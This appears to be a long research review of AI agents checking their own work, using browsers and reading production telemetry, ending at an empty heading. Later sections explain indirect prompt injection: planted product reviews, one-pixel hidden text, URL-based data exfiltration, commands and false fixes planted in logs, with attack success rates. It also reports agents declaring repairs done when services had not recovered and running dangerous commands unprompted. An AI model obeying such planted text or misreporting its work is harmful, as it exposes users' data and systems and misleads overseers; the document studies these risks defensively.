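The agents that Luo and colleagues studied raised false alarms more often, on roughly 9% of correct solutions, but they also caught and repaired far more errors. If their rates applied to each step of the ten-step task, checking would make results worse overall once the agent damaged more than about one in six of the correct steps it had wrongly flagged. Actual damage may be rarer than that. In a later experiment, agents that Luo and colleagues had given extra training in checking turned a correct solution into a wrong one in fewer than 2% of attempts.

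These calculations assume that the steps are independent, but in real work they often aren't. A misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step and the checks too. Dastidar's formula implies that checks become more valuable as tasks get longer, but the GAIA results were too imprecise to test this.

### The same agent with and without visual feedback

Compilers and spreadsheets return text or numbers, while browsers and screenshots give agents visual feedback. Several experiments in 2026 compared the same agent with and without visual feedback, and the improvement in success rate ranged from zero to 12 percentage points.

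*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 real bugs from 200 open-source web applications. Each bug appears only after a sequence of user actions. The agent gets the source code, a running copy of the application, a browser, and a request that names only an area of the product, such as board sharing. A separate agent then grades the repair by using the application.

The standard prompt tells the agent to test in the browser like a real user. When Yao and colleagues removed that instruction but left the browser installed, GPT-5.6 Luna opened it on 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. With the instruction, both used it on every task, and GLM 5.3's pass rate rose from 31.5% to 43.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 39.5% to 42.0%, a difference of five tasks that could easily be chance. Using the browser more did not reliably help. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 517 browser actions per task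 and passed 28.0%, while Claude Fable 5.1 used the browser in only a quarter of its turns and passed 56.5%.

Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, found no benefit from giving coding agents a browser. Agents built the same application, a shared board for team discussions, from one detailed specification, and a person scored each result on 14 criteria. The Playwright browser tool barely changed Claude Opus 4.7's score but raised the median cost by 42% at one reasoning setting and 68% at a higher one. Most of the extra cost came from rereading a session that screenshots and tool results had made longer. Moving to the higher reasoning setting cost 9% to 29% more and increased the number of runs that worked perfectly the first time from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18.

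The two experiments differ mainly in where the faults were. In Mehta's 90 runs, more than half of the first-attempt failures occurred in installing or packaging the application, before there was any page to look at. The agents may have worked in a Unix-like environment while the evaluator tested on Windows, so a program could run for the agent and fail for the evaluator. A browser could not reveal that, but a test build on the right kind of machine might have. Mehta's comparison is also limited because it used one task and six runs per setting, and scores were already close to the maximum. Still, the browser tool did not reduce even visible faults in an earlier comparison with Opus 4.6, where interface faults appeared in three of seven runs with the tool and one of seven without it.

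For desktop programs, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding with Eyes*, separated the use of vision to find a bug from its use to fix one. Their system assigns the two jobs to different agents, all running Gemini 3 Flash, and they tested it on 984 programs:

| Finding bugs | Fixing bugs | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text only | 24.79% | $0.135 |
| Operates the program and sees the screen | Text description of the bug | 27.64% | $0.196 |
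| Operates the program and sees the screen | Description and screenshot | 28.29% | $0.206 |

Most of the gain came from finding bugs. Once one agent had described a fault in words, a screenshot did little to help another agent fix it. Costs also rose by about half, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the text-only version would have improved with the same extra budget.

An agent may also get more from looking carefully at material it already has. In *AnimWeb-Bench*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked Codex to reproduce animated web pages from videos. Codex tended to shrink the video frames and arrange them on one sheet, which hid details. Telling it to inspect each frame at full size raised its motion scores by 11.6% to 15.6% and its static appearance scores by 7.3% to 22.0%, in relative terms. Also giving it a recording of its own page raised the motion scores by another 4.0% to 7.0% but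 barely affected static appearance. Because Zhang and Li wrote the instruction after studying Codex's mistakes on this test, it may help less elsewhere.

A browser can also change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers online tasks such as collecting insurance quotes, Codex passed 32.0% of 25 tasks both when it could only search the web and when it could operate websites directly.

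### Errors in reading screenshots

A screenshot helps only if the model reads it correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Partly hidden objects were a recurring problem.

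More reasoning helped little on vision problems. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its reliability rose from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision problems, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and symbol problems. If a model misperceives an image, it can reason at length and still be working from the wrong facts.

These figures do not measure how often agents misread screenshots, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already failed, allowed no tools, and mostly did not use pictures of software. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to be right on four tries at each of four similar questions, the average for those five dropped to 85.8%. That drop is relevant to an agent that reads dozens of screenshots during one task. *HumanSightBench*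 (2026) also found that the models shared a weakness in counting. In an early round of testing, 61.8% of its counting questions were not solved by any model.

Agents can avoid some of these errors by getting text or numbers from the browser instead of a screenshot. A script can count the rows in a table or find the exact position of a button, and the agent can use screenshots only to check appearance.

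### No evidence, misread evidence and failed repair

An agent can deliver wrong work because it did not see a fault, saw it but misjudged it, or recognized it but could not fix it. A new observation tool mainly helps with the first problem, so its value depends on how often each one occurs.

Yao and colleagues measured how far 14 agents got toward repairing bugs. The agents reached the feature containing the bug in 75.4% of runs, identified the faulty behavior in 50.0%, found the cause in 43.8%, and repaired it in 41.0%. The largest drop was between reaching the feature and identifying the faulty behavior.

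Some of those agents lacked evidence because they never performed the action that would have revealed the bug, even though all of them had a browser and a running application. In one online shop, Grok 4.6 fixed several faults on the account page but never tried the photo upload, which was the broken part.

Some agents saw evidence of a bug but did not fix it. In a project-management program called Focalboard, a board that one user shared never appeared in the other user's sidebar. Yao and colleagues examined four agents that all reached the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other problems. Claude Opus 5 concluded that the behavior was intentional because the program's existing tests did not require the sidebar to change. Its error was in its oracle (its standard for correct behavior), so a clearer view of the sidebar would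 not have corrected it.

Agents in general have difficulty noticing problems. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered websites in ways that a competent user could detect and work around, such as changing the page's content or the server's responses. The success rate of six browser agents fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points, compared with 10.0 points for people doing the same tasks for the first time.

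Agents in Yao and colleagues' tasks could usually fix a bug once they knew what it was. When the prompt described the bug and the correct behavior, five agents that had passed between 35.0% and 51.5% of tasks passed at least 96.0%. But Luo and colleagues found that agents repaired only half of the errors their checks had exposed. The tasks were different, and a raw error message helps less than a full description of the bug. Luo and colleagues also counted an error as exposed whenever a check's output contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked the contradiction, so some of the failed repairs happened because the agent misread the evidence.

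Agents can learn to make better use of the evidence they already have. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model produce a first solution, then had a stronger model take over in the same terminal to check and repair it. They trained the smaller model on the stronger one's part of the work. Three models trained this way improved by 9.7, 11.6 and 16.9 percentage points on TerminalBench2.1, with no access beyond the same terminal. Part of the gain came from better first solutions, but a somewhat larger part came from what the agents did afterward.

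## What can go wrong when an agent reads web pages?

A web page is an easy place to plant an indirect prompt injection, because anyone who controls part of the page can add text to the agent's prompt. In an early and influential paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on applications they had built. They argued that once a program fetches outside content and calls other services, an attacker can affect its users remotely.

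*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which agents running GPT-4 were vulnerable to this attack 24% to 47% of the time. Current models do much better, but they still have the weakness that makes the attack possible.

### How text on a page becomes a task

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare office chair prices using a browser that is signed in to the user's email.

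1. An attacker posts a review on a shop's product page. Part of the review tells any AI assistant to open the user's email and forward recent messages to a certain address.
2. The agent opens the page, and the harness adds the page's text to the prompt, including the review.
3. The model reads the user's request and the review as one stream of text.
4. If the model treats the review's instruction as part of its job, it requests a tool call that opens the email. The harness runs that call as it would any other.

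The attack works because the model has no separate channel for instructions. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in June 2025 that everything "eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", and that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Developers can label web content as untrusted and train models to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, but a language model takes both through the same input. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

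According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker can target an agent without breaking into anything, just by placing content where the agent will find it, such as in a web page, an email or a database record. The attacker can also do this without choosing a particular victim. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one email with hidden instructions, sent to a thousand inboxes, could reach every agent asked to summarize them.

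### Why a signed-in browser is worse than a page fetch

The simplest web tool downloads a public page and returns its text. It isn't logged in as the user, so the agent gets the same page as any anonymous visitor. Instructions injected into the page can still mislead the agent or cause it to misuse its other tools, but the download itself doesn't give the agent access to the user's accounts.

A signed-in browser holds cookies, small pieces of data that sites use to recognize a logged-in user. When an agent uses that browser, the sites treat its clicks as the user's. So a developer who shares an everyday browser with an agent to debug one page may also expose email, cloud storage and the company's payment account.

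Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the bank balance in the next. But an agent that can look at both tabs can copy information between them. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers in early 2026. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of them, injected text on one page could make the agent read data from another site. In those four browsers, the protection depended on the model refusing the injected instruction.

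The security firm LayerX documented another flaw in June 2026. When its researchers presented a request for sensitive data as part of a game with its own rules, the agents stopped applying their usual restrictions. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet among the affected browsers. Both studies show that these products had exploitable flaws, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter such an attack.

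### How reading can send data out

An agent that is allowed to read pages but not to submit forms or send messages can still leak data just by opening a page, because the browser has to send a request to load it. The address in that request can carry extra text, just as the address of a search results page often contains the search terms. If an attacker gets the agent to load a page from the attacker's server, using an address that ends with a customer's email, the attacker can find the email in the server's records.

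Willison's collection *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor of an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. An online integration guide contained hidden instructions in type one pixel high. The instructions led Google's Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the developer's workspace, then send them out by using a browser agent to visit a malicious site.

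### The lethal trifecta and the checkout bug

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. In the Antigravity demonstration, the workspace held the private data, the integration guide was the untrusted content, and the browser provided the external communication.

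An agent investigating the double charges at the online shop could easily end up with the same combination. Suppose the owner lets it look through real orders on the shop's administration page, using a browser with unrestricted internet access. Each order contains the customer's name and address, plus a delivery note where the customer can type anything. A malicious customer could write an instruction there. If the model complies, the agent sends other customers' details to the attacker's server by loading a URL that contains them. This can happen even though the agent has read-only permission and the hostile text is on the shop's own page.

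Removing any one of the three would stop this theft:

- **Private data.** A test copy with invented customers has no real addresses to steal.
- **Untrusted content.** A report that shows only the time and amount of each charge gives the customer nowhere to write an instruction.
- **A way out.** A browser that can open only the shop's pages cannot reach the attacker's server. The agent could still leak data by posting it somewhere public on the shop's site, such as a product review, so the owner would have to prevent that too.

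The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an agent that passes it can still do other harm. If the agent also holds a payment key that permits refunds, an instruction in the delivery note could lead it to refund the attacker's order, even if no private data leaves the shop.

### How often do attacks succeed?

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker made, whether the attacker could adapt, and which safeguards were in use. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026. Anthropic's safeguards include probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Anthropic's auto mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. Both companies also reported results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that collects successful attacks from public contests.

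"Computer use" in the table means that the agent operates programs through the screen, as a person would.

| Test and model | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt? | Safeguards against injection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test, Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | No, the attacks came from tests on an older model | Off | 2.64% of attempts |
| Same browser test, Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | No | Auto mode | 0% |
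| Anthropic's computer-use test, Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Yes, an automated attacker practices on the same scenarios | Off, then probes on | 0.07% of attempts in both cases |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 | 1, then up to 15 per scenario | No, a fixed set of 1,804 attacks | Off | 0.1% with one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-6 Astra | Up to 15 per scenario | No, a fixed set of 1,810 attacks | OpenAI's safeguards on | 8.5% within 15 |

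The 0% result is encouraging, but no successes in 1,100 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%. The rate could be higher still, because ten attempts at one scenario provide less evidence than attempts at ten different ones. The attacks were also old ones that Anthropic's testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who could study Fable 5.1 in auto mode might do better.

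On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating programs through the screen. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of those cases, compared with 0.3% for coding and none for other tool use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports only a combined figure, which is 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' results are not strictly comparable because the attacks and safeguards differed slightly.

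One of Anthropic's other protections made injection easier. When a classifier detects content related to hacking, it can pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. In the browser test, 20 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded against Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low in severity. It has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which these figures don't cover.

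People attacking live models have had more success than the best benchmark results suggest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Participants could see the whole conversation, so they could learn from a failed attack and revise it, which a real attacker usually cannot do. But an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also met criteria for concealing it.

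Every model in the contest was vulnerable. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. So an attacker who doesn't know which agent will visit a page has good reason to develop attacks against the most resistant one available.

### What happens over many attempts?

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

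1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios resist almost everything and others give way easily. Repeated attempts on the same target therefore usually achieve less than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model on a Gray Swan benchmark, which can be set beside Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1:

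| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Fable 5.1, browser, safeguards off | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 14% |

The last row shows that a per-attempt rate can be misleading. Fable 5.1 followed an injected instruction in 2 of 2,800 attempts. But the two successes came in different scenarios, so an attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario succeeded in 2 of the 14 scenarios.

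A real attacker would struggle to make 200 attempts on one agent without anyone noticing. It is much easier to put one hostile page in front of many agents. If 10,000 agents read a page that succeeds 0.1% of the time, it will compromise an average of ten of them, whether or not the attempts are independent.

For the owner of a single agent, the risk from injection depends mainly on how many hostile pages the agent reads, not on how many pages it reads in total. If each hostile page has an independent 0.1% chance of a successful attack, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after about 690 hostile pages. At 2.64% per page, it reaches 50% after about 26.

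### Is the risk small enough to accept?

Developers who want agents to have browsers can point to how quickly models have improved at resisting attacks. In February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-based system had a 78.6% chance of succeeding without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. By September, the comparable figure for Fable 5.1 was 14%. In an earlier version of the browser test, with 129 scenarios, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5. In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted.

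About five weeks later, Anthropic reported results from a stronger automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. In 40 coding scenarios, the previous attacker had succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. The new one succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without probes and 18.21% with them. Some of those requests went to the older Opus 4.8, but the attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Against Fable 5.1 with probes on, it succeeded in 12.80% of attempts and found at least one working attack in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

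Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker practiced on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Outside attackers usually don't know how their target works, and repeated attempts may expose them. The results also come from coding tasks, so they don't measure browser risk. But they show that a low rate against one attacker may not hold against a better one. Anthropic's browser test used old, fixed attacks, so a better attacker might succeed more often than its results suggest.

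An agent checking its own work seldom needs the open web. When it opens its own app on an isolated copy, it sees pages that it or its developers wrote, and outsiders have little opportunity to add anything. Most of the benefit that Yao, Rajasekaran and their colleagues observed came from this kind of use. Operating live websites did not raise Codex's success rate on EverydayBench. The available evidence therefore gives developers more reason to let an agent open its own app than to connect it to their signed-in browser.

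But an isolated copy can still contain hostile text. Developers often fill test systems with production data to make them behave realistically. If the shop's owner does this, the copy will contain the malicious delivery note and the real customers' addresses. Invented data avoids both problems, although it may leave out the unusual order that caused the bug.

Many apps also load material from other companies, such as advertisements, chat windows and maps. Anthropic counts embedded documents, advertisements and scripts that load with the page among the places where an attacker could put instructions. A copy of the shop may request this outside material from the same servers as the live site. Replacing the material with stand-ins prevents attackers from using it to reach the agent, but then the agent can't check whether the real versions work.

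Documentation is harder to avoid. To repair the checkout page, an agent might look up how Stripe handles repeated requests, then follow a search result to a forum or a stranger's integration guide. Hostile pages of this sort exist outside the laboratory. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections, includes 32,187 test pairs based on injections found on live web pages between September 2025 and September 2026. That figure doesn't show what share of all pages is hostile, so it can't be used to calculate the risk per visit. But a developer who carefully isolates the app may still let the same agent search the web from a workspace that holds source code and passwords. PromptArmor exploited this combination in Antigravity.

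## Should agents read production logs and metrics?

An isolated copy of the system keeps strangers' text away from an agent, but the agent will then miss faults that appear only under real traffic, such as the 26-hour payment retry in the checkout example.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes another example in its set of test problems for agents. In a hotel-booking program, each service waits only 50 milliseconds for a reply from another and then tries again, up to 30 times. With few users this does no harm, so a test that sends one request at a time would pass. At 3,000 requests per second, a brief shortage of computing power delays the replies, and the program retries all the requests at once. The retries then keep the system overloaded after the shortage has passed.

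Bugs that escape testing are a common cause of outages. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration errors accounted for 39.5% of the most serious incidents. An agent that can read production logs and metrics may be able to trace such a fault to its cause, and can then check whether its fix worked for real users.

### How an agent diagnoses an incident

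Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, describe a failure much like one the online shop could have. A new release of the payment service keeps data in memory and never discards it. As memory fills up, the service keeps pausing to free some space. Payments slow down, the checkout page retries them, and the extra requests slow everything further. An agent could work backward from the symptom:

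1. An alert reports that checkout is slow.
2. Metrics show when the slowdown started, and that the payment service's memory use has been climbing since about the same time.
3. Traces of individual slow orders show that most of the delay is in the payment service, and that checkout called it several times for a single order.
4. The payment service's logs record long pauses to free memory.
5. Deployment records show that a new version went live shortly before the memory use began to climb.
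6. The agent, or an engineer, restores the old version and watches whether the service recovers.

Self-verification can go wrong at the last step. Restarting the payment service would also speed up checkout for a while, so an agent that restarted it and took a quick look at the metrics would wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed. Zhao and colleagues consider the service recovered only when response times and work queues are both back to acceptable levels.

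Each kind of telemetry also has gaps. When a payment service has a fault, retries can make checkout look more broken than the payment service itself, and many companies keep traces for only a sample of requests.

### How well do agents diagnose and repair faults?

Researchers test this skill by breaking a system on purpose. AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft Research and several universities, has 86 incident scenarios across three applications, according to *AOI* (2026). Agents have to detect a fault, locate it, explain it or repair it. Clark and colleagues reused 34 problems from AIOpsLab and a similar benchmark, ITBench, and found them fairly easy for strong models. Stratus, an agent designed for this work, repaired 83.3% of them.

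The benchmarks that followed in 2026 are harder. SREGym adds hardware faults and failures with several causes. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) keeps traffic running and checks that each repair lasts. SRE-Marathon gives agents a stream of overlapping faults, some caused by code changes that had passed their unit tests. An older benchmark, OpenRCA, gives agents recorded telemetry and requires them only to identify the cause. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) reports that Codex scored 45% on OpenRCA, compared with 32% for a specialized agent running the same model.

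| Benchmark | Size | The agent's job | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 tasks | Find the cause in recorded telemetry | 45% for Codex with GPT-5.5 |
| SREGym | 90 problems | Diagnose and repair a live system | At best 72.6% diagnosed, 78.5% repaired, 60.7% both |
| Incident-Arena | 20 tasks | Make a repair that lasts under traffic | 64.3% for the best configuration, using GPT-6 Astra |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 faults per run | Notice, locate and repair overlapping faults | Best score 41.3 out of 100, with at most 2.4% of faults repaired |

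The low repair rate in SRE-Marathon is partly due to its rules. Tian and colleagues used two inexpensive models, gave them less than two minutes at a time, and removed each fault after four to twelve minutes whether or not the agent had fixed it. In a shorter run with five faults, one of the agents handled 16.7% from start to finish, compared with none in the full runs. Clark and colleagues' models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also have successors.

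Missing data doesn't explain most of the failures these researchers describe. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion from AIOpsLab, where agents with identical metrics, traces and logs differed widely in accuracy. In SREGym, agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. When Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated disturbances, every agent's diagnosis rate fell by 2 to 11 percentage points. Some agents found evidence of the real fault but discarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

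The OpenRCA agent has the same habit and often fails to examine all the files it has, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). Agents can also look in the wrong place. When Clark and colleagues made a disk return occasional errors, every run of Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's code, and none proposed checking the disk. Claude Code and Codex had access to metrics and traces throughout SREGym, but queries to the monitoring systems made up only 2% to 3% of their tool calls. They relied mainly on commands that showed the system's logs and current state.

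Even a correct diagnosis may be partly a guess, and an engineer reading it can't easily tell. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that in the successor to OpenRCA, a large share of correct answers lacked adequate grounding. Fu and colleagues cite a similar result from another benchmark, where accuracy was 76% but the score for whether the evidence supported the answer was only 38%.

Telemetry can still help an agent whose diagnosis is wrong. In SREGym, agents repaired 68% to 89% of faults after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% after an incorrect one. When the diagnosis was incorrect, they sometimes succeeded by recognizing a symptom and applying a standard remedy without understanding the cause. In other cases they saw that the failure persisted, formed a new diagnosis and tried again.

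In Incident-Arena, agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but 672 of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures (340), the service had not recovered when the agent declared success, usually because the agent hadn't cleared damage left by the fault, such as a backlog of work or duplicate records. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept adjusting settings after it had fixed them. Among runs with a complete fix, 70% passed when the agent made no further changes, compared with 53% when it made more.

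These agents could query metrics and logs at any time, so they could have seen that the service still had problems. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents need to verify the repair under load and then leave it alone.

### Does the telemetry have to come from production?

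SREGym, Incident-Arena and SRE-Marathon all run on test systems with artificial traffic. In 15 of Incident-Arena's 20 tasks, the fault appears only under load, which a traffic generator can supply. So a developer can expose many load-related faults in an isolated copy of the system, as Lopopolo's team did when it had Codex measure startup times using local telemetry.

However, a traffic generator reproduces only the behavior someone thought to include. The shop's owner would have to suspect the overnight retry before simulating it. Production telemetry is most valuable for faults nobody anticipated. The benchmarks can't measure that value well because their designers planted every fault, and none of the benchmarks compares the same agent with and without production data.

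Evidence from real deployments is also thin. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 22 operations systems that use language models. Fourteen only advised people, six investigated with read-only access, and two could change the systems they managed. Neither of those two had been tested in a controlled comparison in production. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, also found fairly strong evidence for reading and diagnosis and much less for agents that make changes. This is a good reason to let an agent read telemetry without giving it permission to repair the system, although telemetry can still contain text written by an attacker.

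### How outsiders write to a company's logs

When a program fails, it usually records the input that caused the failure. If a customer types something unexpected into an online shop's address field and the server crashes, the customer's text may appear word for word in the error log. Servers also record the web addresses visitors request, the usernames they try, and the text each browser sends to identify itself. A visitor can set all of these without an account. An agent that reads the log takes in this text along with its task, just as it would when reading a hostile web page.

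Keeping an agent off the open web therefore doesn't keep strangers' text out of its prompt. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends that designers of such systems assume an attacker can write text that appears verbatim in telemetry. Even a blocked attack can leave text in the logs. In an August 2026 demonstration reported by SC Media, researchers at the security company Tenet sent a request containing planted text that a Cloudflare firewall was bound to reject. The firewall logged the request, including the planted text, for an agent to read later. The same technique worked on agents connected to the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry.

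Test output can carry customers' text too. *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes an agent that investigates failures reported by Cypress, a tool for testing websites. A customer's note ended up in a failure message. Mikhalev tried three open models, and one of them acted on the note in 156 of 165 cases. The limits Mikhalev had placed on the agent contained the damage.

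### Do agents obey commands planted in logs?

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models acting as cloud debugging assistants in April 2026. Shah wrote 32 attacks and placed them in realistic logs, error reports and build output. Each contained a harmful command, such as one to give an account more permissions, copy data out, or download and run an attacker's program. Each model faced every attack five times under each set of instructions. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

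The standard instructions told the agent it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. A second version told it to report its findings and not apply fixes. Shah also gave the models ten harmless logs to see how often they ran dangerous commands when nobody was attacking them.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it after being told not to apply fixes | Ran a dangerous command after reading a harmless log |
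|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns of results count an attack as successful only if the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly, which leaves out some bad outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognized an attack, removed the suspicious web address from the command, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran a dangerous command of its own in 19.4% of trials. It flagged the injection in 71.9% of trials, so noticing an attack didn't always make it cautious.

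Logs can cause problems even without an attacker. Some of the harmless logs described incidents that engineers had already resolved, including the steps they took. An agent that treats those steps as instructions may repeat a repair the system no longer needs.

Shah points out that the figures are an upper bound for agents that can only read, because they cannot run the planted command. All eight models are at least several months old, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The 160 trials per model repeat the same 32 attacks, so even Sonnet's 0% is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

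For most models, an instruction not to apply fixes worked almost as well as removing the tools. But Llama still ran the planted command in nearly a third of trials. Removing the tools works for any model, so the owner doesn't have to trust the chosen one to follow the instruction every time.

Microsoft's filter and an open-source filter each caught one of the 32 attacks, and Google's caught none. Amazon's doesn't inspect tool results. But the filters recognized the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the planted commands look like routine operational text.

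### Why plausible explanations are harder to resist

GPT-4o rejected one of Shah's most obvious attacks in all five trials, but it obeyed a different attack in all five that presented the command as the fix prescribed by an invented company procedure. An error log is a natural place to find a suggested fix, so a planted one doesn't stand out.

In a 2026 USENIX Security study, Pasquini and colleagues exploited this weakness. They sent requests designed to cause errors and put a false explanation of those errors into the system's telemetry. Agents that noticed ordinary injected instructions still accepted the false explanations and took harmful action to fix the supposed problem.

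Tenet reported a similar attack in June 2026 on coding agents connected to Sentry, which collects error reports from running programs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the planted reports looked just like Sentry's own guidance, and the agent could not verify whether a real crash had produced them. Read-only access to Sentry did not prevent the attack, because the agent ran the planted command through its own command line.

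Tenet also tried instructing agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the malicious code. The company's chief executive, Barak Sternberg, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent treats the fix as the result of its own investigation, so it does not apply a warning about outside sources. This is a security vendor's interpretation of its own tests, but it suggests why Shah's instruction, "Do not apply fixes", was more effective. That instruction restricts what the agent does, whatever it believes, whereas a warning about untrusted data requires the agent to recognize which of its beliefs came from an attacker.

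An attacker can mislead an agent that uses logs to check its own work, even without getting it to run a harmful command. Suppose the attacker adds text to the shop's log that falsely attributes the double charges to a fraud check. The agent might weaken the fraud check in its next code change and report the bug as solved.

### Can software clean the logs first?

Pasquini and colleagues also developed a defense that cleans telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on telemetry having a regular structure and on text from users usually mattering little to a diagnosis. In their experiments, it reliably blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

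In the payment-service example, the agent needs memory use, timings and version numbers, none of which a customer types. Removing customer text works less well when that text causes the bug, such as when an unusual character in a name crashes the checkout page. If the software removes the name, the agent loses the detail it needs to reproduce the bug.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes keeping such text but separating it from the fields that the cloud provider fills in. The software shortens the text, neutralizes special characters, and marks it as data before it reaches the model. This preserves more evidence, but the model still reads the attacker's words. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found that labels of this kind gave only partial protection.

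### When the agent can only write a summary

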